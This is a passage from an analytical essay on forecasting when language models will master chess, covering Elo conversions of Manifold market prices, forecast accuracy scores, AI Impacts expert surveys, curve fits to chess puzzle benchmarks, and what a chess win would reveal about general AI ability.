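mr_mino also used his prices to estimate how strong the models would be. He took each price as a model's expected score against him and solved the Elo formula for the model's rating:

rating = 1900 + 400 × log10(price / (1 − price))

For a price of 20%, the ratio is 0.25 and its logarithm is about −0.602, so the rating is 1900 − 241, or 1659. His 2025 prices of 50%, 69%, 85% and 91% gave ratings of 1900, 2039, 2202 and 2302. By the same method, the April 2026 prices give 1670 for models announced before 2027, 1872 before 2028 and 2120 before 2029.

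He called these ratings upper bounds because he might play several models in a year, and a win by any one of them settles the question for that year and every later one. Suppose he plays ten models, each with a 10% chance of winning and no chance of a draw. If the games are independent, the chance that at least one model wins is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The formula converts 65% to a rating of about 2008, but each model's 10% chance corresponds to a rating of only about 1518.

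The formula can also give a misleading rating when a forecaster is uncertain about a model's strength. Someone who thinks the next model is equally likely to be rated 1500 or 2300 expects it to score 0.09 against an opponent rated 1900 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. The average is 0.50, which the formula converts to 1900, a rating this person is sure the model won't have.

In other cases, the converted rating is too low, so it isn't really an upper bound. A forecaster might give an 80% chance to a model rated 2500 and a 20% chance to one rated 1200 that keeps losing track of the board. The expected score is then about 78%, even with only one game. The formula converts this to 2120, which is below both the probability-weighted average of the two ratings, 2240, and the more likely rating, 2500.

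Draws also lower the converted rating, because the options for "any model" require a win, whereas the Elo formula counts a draw as half a point. A model exactly as strong as mr_mino that drew 30% of its games would win 35% and lose 35%. A price of 35% would then convert to about 1790, 110 points too low. Models also play Black in every game, a disadvantage that Kolasani and colleagues valued at 35 points in their benchmark.

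The formula works better for options on a single model, because there is only one game and a draw settles the option at 50%. In April 2026, Gemini 4 stood at 27%, GPT-6 at 20% and Grok 5 at 13%, which correspond to ratings of about 1730, 1660 and 1570. The Lichess-scale leaderboard later listed estimated FIDE ratings of 2130 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1760 for GPT-6 Astra. If those estimates are right, the traders ranked the two models correctly but underestimated both.

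The prices of 27% for Gemini 4 and 21% for "any model announced before 2027" can be consistent, because Gemini 4 could have come out after 2026 and its option also gained value from a possible draw. A 20% chance of winning and a 14% chance of drawing, for example, would give 27%.

Applying the formula to the super grandmaster market makes little sense, because the price also depends on how likely a suitable game is. A price of 42% against an opponent rated 2700 would convert to a rating of 2644, but if there were only an even chance of a suitable game, the same price would convert to nearly 3000.

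### Why a wrong price can last for years

Manifold's *Calibration* argues that if markets were less accurate than experts, the experts could make a lot of money by correcting them. This works only if the experts have enough mana and are willing to leave it in the market until the question resolves. Both conditions are doubtful for a market that runs for almost six years.

Suppose a trader in June 2026 thinks the chance of a win over a super grandmaster is 35%. At a price of 42%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.58 and has an expected payout of Ṁ0.65. The expected profit is 12%, but the trader has to wait two and a half years for it, so the annual return is only about 4.5%. If quick bets elsewhere on the site earn 20% a year, the trader would pay at most 0.65/1.2^2.56, or Ṁ0.41, for NO. The price of YES would have to rise to 59% before this trader would bet to correct it.

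Buyers of YES are paid as soon as a model wins, while buyers of NO always have to wait for the deadline. The price of a distant event can therefore stay too high even when most traders think it is.

For very likely events, the effect can reverse. In mr_mino's market, YES on any model announced before 2034 cost Ṁ0.87. A trader who was 98% sure of a win would expect to gain about 13%, which is less than 2% a year if the win came at the end of the period, or about 5% if it came in late 2028. Few people would buy for that return, so the prices of the latest deadlines probably understate traders' confidence. mr_mino warned that his ratings were very rough because the market used play money and long-term options had an opportunity cost.

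Traders' comments show that such constraints affected real bets. In 2024, AdamK considered buying YES against a large NO order, but said he would have to wait for another market to resolve first. Another trader sold Ṁ652 of NO to pay for other trades, while still thinking that a model wouldn't beat a super grandmaster. In mr_mino's market, Magnify predicted that in 2032 models would still collapse after the opening. mr_mino told him to bet NO, but he replied that he had no mana left, so his prediction did not affect the price.

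A single large order can have the opposite effect. The standing order for Ṁ25,000 of NO at 55% would buy about 55,600 shares at Ṁ0.45 each. YES buyers would have to spend roughly Ṁ30,600 taking the other side of that order before the price could rise above 55%. Until they do, that trader's opinion caps the price.

Traders are also betting on how the market's creator, MP, will rule. MP doesn't bet in his market, but he wrote on Manifold that he disliked the idea of superintelligence arriving soon and called the market his "biggest hope for long timelines". There is no sign that his views have affected a ruling, but a trader who worried that they might could reasonably value YES a little lower. The price would then fall without any change in expectations about chess.

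### How accurate the platforms have been

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, one subtracts the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast probability and squares the result. The score is the average over all questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

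A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so researchers often compare it with a simple baseline. *Evaluating the Wisdom of the Crowd*, a study of weather markets, uses a skill score with the base rate of past events as the baseline. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's, so it is 0 for a forecaster who matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one.

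Two of mr_mino's options have a known price from before the outcome. DeepSeek-V4 was priced at 1.4% before its game and lost, for a score of 0.0002. "Any model announced before 2026" was priced at 20% in 2025. The later options had not resolved as YES by April 2026, so no such model had won, and the score is 0.04. The average of 0.02 is close to a perfect 0, but someone who had said 0% both times would have scored exactly 0. These results can't show whether the traders are good at recognising a model that will win, because no model had won yet.

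There is more evidence about the platforms as a whole. Astral Codex Ten reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus forecasts with simple estimates based mainly on how often earlier questions of the same kind had resolved yes. On AI questions, Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.160 and the simple estimates had 0.248, which gives Metaculus a skill score of about 35%. Its advantage was smaller on AI than on the average topic, which suggests that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects but far from impossible.

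Nikos Bosse compared the two platforms in *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*. On 64 yes-or-no questions that appeared on both, the average score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of them. Bosse disclosed that he worked for Metaculus, and he didn't choose the questions at random. Metaculus also had many more forecasters per question, so its advantage might come from the size of the crowd rather than the lack of trading.

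*Manifold Markets isn't very good* cites a larger gap from the platforms' own statistics, 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold. This comparison is weaker than Bosse's because the platforms ask different questions, and one may have had easier ones. The more relevant criticism for the chess markets is that Manifold's prices were systematically too high, meaning that events happened less often than traders predicted. In a forecasting contest, Manifold's markets also did worse than a plain average of predictions from the same number of people.

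This bias may no longer exist. On Calibration City, a website that wasabipesto built with data from Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket, Manifold's calibration depends on which price is used from each market. Manifold looks almost perfectly calibrated at the midpoint of a market's life, when events priced at 40% happen about 40% of the time, but it looks underconfident when the price is averaged over the market's whole life.

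A market's average price over time is misleading. A perfect market on whether a coin will land heads would be priced at 50% before the toss and, if the coin landed heads, at 100% afterwards. If both periods were equally long, the average would be 75%. Every such market with an average of 75% would resolve yes, so the traders would seem too cautious even though they had made no mistake.

Play-money markets can be accurate. Hypermind (2026), which runs one, reports a skill score of 50.2% on yes-or-no questions, measured against pure chance. Using the same method, it reports about the same accuracy for the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but it fits the evidence from mr_mino's market, where the worst errors had more to do with a lack of traders and a long wait than with the currency.

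All these scores come from resolved questions, so they tend to leave out questions with distant deadlines. The scores are therefore better evidence about a Manifold market that closes next month than about one that closes in 2029. The super grandmaster market's eventual score will depend on which price one uses. If no model wins, the January 2025 price of 67% will score 0.45 and the June 2026 price of 42% will score 0.18.

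Khoja's forecast of 80% for a similar event would score 0.64 if no model wins and 0.04 if one does. The market's 42% would score 0.18 and 0.34. Khoja's forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 61%, halfway between the two forecasts. One result can't establish the true chance, so whichever forecast scores better on this question may do so by luck.

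## Expert surveys and trend lines

Most of the prediction markets on these milestones opened in 2023 or later and haven't resolved yet. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine-learning researchers about games and translation since 2016, so several of the dates the researchers gave have already passed.

### Four rounds of answers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, they collected answers from 352 of the 1,634 researchers they had contacted (21%), all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. AI Impacts ran the second round, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT came out, and asked authors from the same two conferences almost the same questions.

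Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with participants recruited from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts collected responses for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a reply, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had more respondents.

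Each round included two very general questions, about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do so for every occupation. The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
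| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest survey round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits. These researchers see new models first, so having too few of them could make the forecast dates too late. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

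### A date that depends on the question

AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents estimate the chance that something will be feasible within a fixed number of years, for example 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with a settled opinion would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

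In 2023, respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 34 years away, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date had moved since the previous survey. Asking about fixed years produced later dates in earlier surveys too. A list of years that ends 50 years out may make a long wait seem normal, but Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

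Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

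AI Impacts combines the answers by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points and averaging the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski of AI Impacts found that more flexible curves would hardly change the result, but that using the median of the respondents instead of the mean would change it a lot. If three people give a 10%, a 20% and a 90% chance for the same year, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. A few very confident people can therefore make the mean reach 50% earlier than the median. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was an improvement.

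The questions about single tasks share these problems but avoid one that affects the chess markets. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system for it in less than a year. A chess forecast on those terms wouldn't depend on whether a grandmaster agreed to play blindfold or whether any laboratory cared about chess.

### The 2016 milestones ten years later

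In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks and received at least 24 answers for each. The combined forecast gave 20 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives the exact wording of several tasks. The table converts the 2016 medians from years after the survey to approximate dates.

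| Milestone | 2016 median | What has happened | Timing against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best people | Mid-2019 | Not reached by that date | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019 | About half a year early, disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in October 2019 | Disputed |
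| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | Early 2023 | EfficientZero came close in 2021, with two hours of play | No clear success by that date |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 games in March 2020 | About five years early, disputed |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | Late 2028 | Open | – |
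| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Early 2034 | Open | – |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person unskilled at translation | Mid-2024 | Probably reached for widely used languages | Roughly on time, no agreed date |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning only from subtitled films | Mid-2026 | No well-known demonstration | Probably late |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | Early 2033 | Open | – |

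Later rounds kept these tasks on the list even if a program had arguably done them already. In 2023, no game or translation task had a median more than ten years away, so every milestone in the table had a median of 2033 or earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the medians for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. On average, they moved one year earlier.

Several of the successes depend on how strictly one reads the wording. Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, won at six-player tables where the chips were reset after every hand, whereas the World Series of Poker is a tournament in which stacks grow and shrink for days. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the benchmark on a standard collection of 57 Atari games, but the console had several hundred. Neither program was a language model, and the language models that played poker against GTO Wizard's program in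 2026 all lost.

AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, is the hardest case to judge. It ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft 2 players, which isn't the same as beating the very best half the time, and it received game data through a special interface instead of watching the screen. The research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 forecasts in a blog post and warned that its verdicts were somewhat subjective. It later changed its verdicts on StarCraft and one other task, which worsened the researchers' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so the researchers did only slightly better, and their advantage depends partly on how a few unclear cases are judged.

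The Go milestone is about learning from little experience. AI Impacts estimates that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, so a program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo did. The question predates chatbots and doesn't specify how to treat a language model that has never played Go but has read a million game records. Its wording, "training only on as many games", suggests that those records should count toward the limit.

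Planned Obsolescence concludes that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but that progress was slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language. Agent57, a system that plays Atari games, is an exception to the slower progress in games. The 2022 survey's forecasts were less accurate early on. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write a school history essay and answer factual questions, abilities that respondents had expected to be years away.

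In a separate 2019 survey, forecasts about individual milestones and about AI in general moved in opposite directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 50% date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076 among people who had also answered in 2016. The 2019 respondents nevertheless expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. AI Impacts cautions that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, which could explain part of either change.

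### Fitting a curve to puzzle scores

A forecaster can also skip the opinions and extend a line through past results. For a benchmark, a straight line fails near the top, because it passes 100% and keeps going. Forecasters therefore often use an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling:

score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches half of L, and k sets how steep the curve is. If the ceiling is 100%, the formula can be rearranged into a straight line:

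ln(score / (1 − score)) = k(t − t₀)

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 at a score of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and 2.9 at 95%.

Epoch AI's chess puzzles can serve as an example, though few scores have been published. The best score was just under 40% on 10 December 2025 and 64%, by GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. If the first score was 39%, the log-odds rose from ln(0.39/0.61) = −0.447 to ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575. That is an increase of 1.022 in seven months, so k is 0.146 per month, and the curve passed 50% around the middle of March 2026.

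The log-odds of 95% are 2.944, which is 2.369 above the 0.575 already reached. At 0.146 per month, closing that gap takes 16.2 months, so the score would reach 95% in November 2027. A straight line through the same two scores would reach 95% at the end of March 2027 and 100% in May.

A logistic curve can always be fitted exactly to two points, so they can't show whether the curve is the right shape. With 100 puzzles, each score also has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the table shows what happens if both scores are off by that much in opposite directions.

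| Assumed scores, December and July | Reaches 80% | Reaches 90% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% and 69% | October 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| 39% and 64% | December 2026 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 44% and 59% | July 2027 | April 2028 | January 2029 |

Errors of ordinary size therefore spread the forecast date for reaching 95% over 20 months. That range may be too wide, because the models all answered the same puzzles and their errors probably partly cancel. But 64% was the best of 55 entries, so it likely includes some good luck, which would mean the real pace is slower than the central curve.

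The Manifold trader who expected the puzzles to saturate in late 2027 wrote in early 2026, before the 64% result, and did not specify a curve or a threshold. His date matches the central estimate if saturation means 95%, but the curve reaches 90% about five months earlier. He thought saturation was unlikely to lead to a strength of 2800, which he expected in late 2028 if at all, and he saw a risk that no grandmaster would play the match. His forecast left hardly any time for the milestone itself, even though he read the benchmark trend as fast.

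### Where the curve can go wrong

The calculation assumes that log-odds keep rising at the same pace. A curve fitted to the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026, all below 1%, couldn't have predicted GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% six months later. Progress could also stall, for example if laboratories stopped training on tasks that resemble chess.

The test also has to stay the same, but Epoch AI changed its test when it released version 2. Adding a version 2 result to the two points above would partly measure the effect of the new software. For example, version 2 gives a model a count of its remaining tokens, which could help it time its answer.

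The value of L is also a guess. Epoch couldn't verify which version of Stockfish had produced the answer key, because it hadn't kept enough records. If a stronger engine would choose a different move in one position out of ten, a perfect player would score about 90%. With L at 90%, the curve through the same two scores reaches 85% in late June 2027 instead of early March, and it never reaches 95%.

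The ceiling also does not correspond to expert play, because no super grandmaster took part in Epoch's trial. The best human score was 75%, or perhaps 80% after adjusting for the harder sample, and the central curve reaches 80% at the end of December 2026. A forecaster can use the curve to estimate when models will match the trial's five participants at finding one move, but needs a separate argument to predict when models will win whole games.

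### Extending a line from money instead of time

Another trader on Manifold, ChinmayTheMathGuy, based his forecast on budgets. He had put online a 50-million-parameter transformer that another developer had trained on chess games for roughly $100. After playing about five games against the model, he rated it around 1400. He argued that a large laboratory could spend a million times as much, so it should be able to produce a far stronger player.

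In the Elo formula, odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 points. If every tenfold increase in spending multiplied the player's odds by ten, six such increases would add 2,400 points and give a rating of 3800, higher than any human's. He also considered a pessimistic case in which skill grows only with the 0.3 power of spending. The gain would then be 6 × 0.3 × 400 = 720 points, for a rating of about 2100, and the player would score about 3% against a super grandmaster rated 2700.

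The two answers differ by 1,700 points because of one exponent he hadn't measured. He expected another thousandfold gain from five years of better hardware and network designs, which would add 360 points in the pessimistic case and bring the rating to about 2480. His small model also learned only chess, so a laboratory that followed his method would end up with a chess network. Getting the same skill into a general model could cost more, or might never seem worth the money. He acknowledged that he could be wrong because strong chess may require searching thousands of positions and can't be compressed into a rule of thumb.

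### The forecasts that were far too slow

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest with the forecasting company Hypermind. The participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier contests. They predicted the best scores that models would have by June 2022 on two benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

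| Benchmark | Best score before the contest | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH. On the log-odds scale, MATH scores rose almost four times as far as the forecasters had predicted, and MMLU scores nearly twice as far. Steinhardt had expected even lower MATH scores than the forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected lower scores still.

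The trend available in 2021 suggested slower progress on the MATH benchmark than occurred. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. Google reached 50% with Minerva, a model that it had trained further on mathematical web pages and papers and that wrote out its reasoning. Forecasters who extrapolated from model size could not account for one company's decision to train specifically for mathematics.

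Some forecasters learned from underestimating earlier progress. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. He had therefore given a 41% chance to a lower MATH score and a 66% chance to a lower MMLU score, so both results were close to the middle of what he expected. In a larger tournament in late 2022, machine-learning researchers did reasonably well on the same benchmarks, by Steinhardt's assessment, while superforecasters again underestimated progress. Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence predicted that one would pass $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who underestimate spending that much will probably underestimate the models' abilities too.

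The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts, but the median expert expected far less than the heads of the leading AI laboratories did. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

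This finding rests on benchmarks, which improve sooner than most things the panel forecasts. An expert could underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right about how many working hours will involve AI in 2030. But for milestones such as the puzzle benchmark, the finding is a reason to make a cautious forecast earlier.

### Why chess has gone the other way

Chess traders seem to have overestimated language models rather than underestimated them. The probability in the super grandmaster market fell from 67% in January 2025 to 42% in June 2026, and traders in mr_mino's market moved their median date for a win over him more than a year later. If forecasters usually underestimate language models, these markets should have moved toward higher probabilities and earlier dates.

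Doubts about the blindfold and about finding a willing grandmaster explain part of the fall in the first market, but not the delay in mr_mino's market.

A better explanation is that companies train models much more for mathematics than for chess. Computers can check chess moves as easily as mathematics answers, but customers pay for models that are good at technical work, and few need chess. Consistent with this, small models improved a great deal at chess and Klingon once researchers trained them for it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still outranks the generally stronger GPT-6 Astra at chess. If the explanation is right, the date of mastery depends heavily on whether a laboratory decides to train for it, and such a decision could quickly bring the date forward, as it did with Minerva.

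Unreliability also hurts a model's results more in chess games than in most benchmarks. A model gets credit for each mathematics problem it solves, whereas one blunder can lose a game it has played well for 30 moves. If a model blunders on 3% of its moves and the blunders are independent, it has a 30% chance of playing 40 moves without one. At 1%, the chance is 67%. This could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol has a modest rating over whole games despite its top puzzle score. Results in games could therefore improve suddenly when the blunder rate gets low enough.

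Traders may have overcorrected as well. The super grandmaster market stood at 34% in April 2023 and rose while people were still absorbing the surprises of 2022 and the first reasoning models. Forecasters had underestimated performance on MATH by 37 points, which was a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress but weak evidence about chess. The comments on the market don't show how many traders reasoned this way.

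It's also too early to call the traders wrong, because their 67% forecast was for the end of 2028. Only one of mr_mino's yearly deadlines had passed by April 2026, and his traders had given it a 20% chance, so they had expected that failure.

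## What reaching a milestone says about general ability

MP opened the super grandmaster market to find out whether a general intelligence can play chess without being created for it. He wrote on Manifold that people aren't chess-playing machines either. A win for a language model would settle the bets but only partly answer his question, since the model might have won through a general ability to reason or because its developer had trained it intensively on chess.

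Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. The truth is probably in between, but considering only the two extremes keeps the arithmetic simple. A forecaster can start with a probability for the deep world, then work out how much to change it if a model beats a super grandmaster, or if none does by the deadline.

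### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(deep | win) = P(win | deep) × P(deep) / [P(win | deep) × P(deep) + P(win | contingent) × P(contingent)]

As an invented example, suppose the forecaster gives the deep world a 30% chance and expects a win with probability 0.6 in that world and 0.3 in the contingent world. After a win, the probability of the deep world rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.21), or 46%. If a laboratory trained its model specially for chess, a win is nearly as likely in the contingent world as in the deep one, say 0.5, and the probability of the deep world rises only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.35), or 34%.

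The change in belief depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 2 in the first calculation and 1.2 in the second. A ratio of 1 would leave the belief at 30%, however impressive the win.

| Situation | Chance of a win, deep world | Chance of a win, contingent world | Belief after a win | Belief after no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% | 20% |
| Special training for chess | 0.6 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% |
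| No special training, and only an even chance of a suitable game | 0.3 | 0.15 | 46% | 26% |

The last row applies to MP's market, where a super grandmaster may never agree to play. If the chance of a game is the same in both worlds, it halves the likelihood of a win in each and leaves the ratio unchanged, so a win is as informative as before. A "no" becomes much less informative, because it may mean only that no game took place.

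Outsiders often won't know whether a laboratory trained its model for chess. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that the laboratory did or didn't, in both worlds, can average the win probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, which gives a belief of 39% after a win. That belief should rise to 46% if the laboratory later discloses that it did not train for chess, or fall to 34% if it discloses that it did.

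### What people take chess to show

People who disagree about what a chess result means mostly disagree about these likelihoods. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a player rated 2100 on Lichess describes playing one game against each major model of spring 2025. The player chose chess because it seemed to be the ability that better reasoning should most obviously improve. If so, a win would be much more likely in the deep world. Kolasani and colleagues' results support this view, since models that reason before answering beat an opponent that plays random moves far more often than models that don't.

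In the first round of chess games, newer models generally lasted longer than older ones. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 got through a full-length game without inventing a move, though neither played especially well. o4-mini, a smaller model, played the best chess in that round and had an advantage over its opponent when it lost track of the game after 15 moves. A follow-up reports that GPT-4.5 did better than any of them, reaching a drawn endgame after 40 moves without a blunder or an invented move. Each model played only one game, so these results can't show how closely chess skill follows reasoning ability.

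AdamK held the opposite view when he called the market on Manifold a countdown to a leading laboratory's decision to train for chess. If he is right, a win would mainly reveal a company's priorities. DeepMind's chess network and Liu and colleagues' small Qwen model support his view, because they show that networks of the same general type learn chess quickly when someone trains them for it. But his view can explain any outcome, since he could say that no laboratory had tried if models stayed weak and that one had if they became strong. It would be easier to test if a laboratory announced a serious attempt and then failed.

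Other traders on Manifold took weak play as a sign of broader weakness. The trader who beat o1 pro reported that it repeatedly lost track of the state of the board. Chess has a small board, fixed rules and no hidden information. A model that can't keep track of 32 pieces will presumably do no better with a legal case or a large program, where far more can change without notice.

Kolasani and colleagues give a reason to doubt that inference. Of the errors their models made, 62% were replies that the software couldn't read as an action, and 38% were illegal moves. Some models chose illegal moves even when given a list of the legal ones. A model could make either kind of error with an accurate picture of the board. Newer models can also build a picture of an unfamiliar situation. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning each game's rules into logical statements and inventing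 its own shorthand to record the current state.

Astra still isn't a strong chess player by the milestone's standards. On ChessBenchLLM, the Lichess-scale leaderboard, each model receives the position in two formats, along with the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. Astra therefore doesn't have to track the current position from memory. It does have to work out positions several moves ahead, and the shorthand that works for a simple puzzle world may not be enough for that. The traders had worried that a model would lose track of the current position, but their worry has narrowed to whether it will misjudge future ones.

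Epoch AI calls the broader significance of chess "low". It runs its chess puzzles anyway because they plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning, cost little, and can be made harder as models improve. It describes them as a "lite" version of video-game benchmarks. These are sensible reasons to run the test, but they don't establish how much the scores mean. If the puzzles do measure planning, a model that gets better at them without special training has presumably improved at more than chess.

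### Mathematics and chess in 2026

The deep view, in its simplest form, predicts that a model that is outstanding at mathematics will also be outstanding at chess. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks writing. But on ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Astra was about 370 points below the best language model in late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, which had an estimated FIDE rating of about 2130. Other leaderboards give lower ratings. The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leader of Kaggle's chess table in April with 1415, and ChessBench rated the same model at 1149.

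Published chess ratings for the best models range from novice to strong amateur, and even the highest is about 570 points short of a super grandmaster. Astra can solve mathematics problems that nearly everyone with a degree in the subject would fail, but many club players who couldn't solve any of them would play chess about as well as it does.

The gap existed before 2026. Kolasani and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, at the first attempt, and did better than 89% of people on a competitive programming site. The best model they tested at chess, o3, was rated only slightly above the average Chess.com user. They conclude that models fail to carry their reasoning in maths and programming over to chess.

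That conclusion is plausible, but the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, because a single blunder can lose a whole chess game. If its errors were independent, a model that solved 98% of Tier 4 problems would have only a 45% chance of getting 40 in a row right (0.98^40). Even this model might look erratic if one mistake in 40 problems counted as a loss.

Chess puzzles shrink the contrast by removing that difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol led Epoch AI's chess puzzles in July 2026, The Aggregate Digest also listed it second of 38 entries on Tier 4, with 83%. Sol was therefore near the top in both subjects when each test consisted of separate problems. This fits the deep view better than Sol's modest rating over whole games does.

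Laboratories also have stronger commercial reasons to train for mathematics than for chess, so a high score in mathematics is likely whether or not a model has a general ability. By the reasoning in the table above, the saturation of FrontierMath is weaker evidence of a general ability than the difficulty of the problems suggests. Few customers need a model to solve cryptic clues, so Astra's perfect record on the *Times* championship crosswords may be better evidence, provided OpenAI didn't train it specially for them.

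### How closely benchmark scores move together

If models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else, reaching one milestone should help a lot in predicting the others. Epoch AI took pairs of benchmarks and compared how the models tested on both ranked on each. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

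This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Other researchers use factor analysis or principal component analysis, related methods for finding a common dimension behind many scores. In practice, one dimension accounts for far more of the differences between models than the roughly 8% that each of 12 unrelated benchmarks would account for.

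*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds the strongest common dimension, and Epoch AI finds the weakest. Three other analyses fall between them: *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses recent frontier models; *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026); and a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes.

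| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | – | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | – | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Published since 2023 | About 50% |

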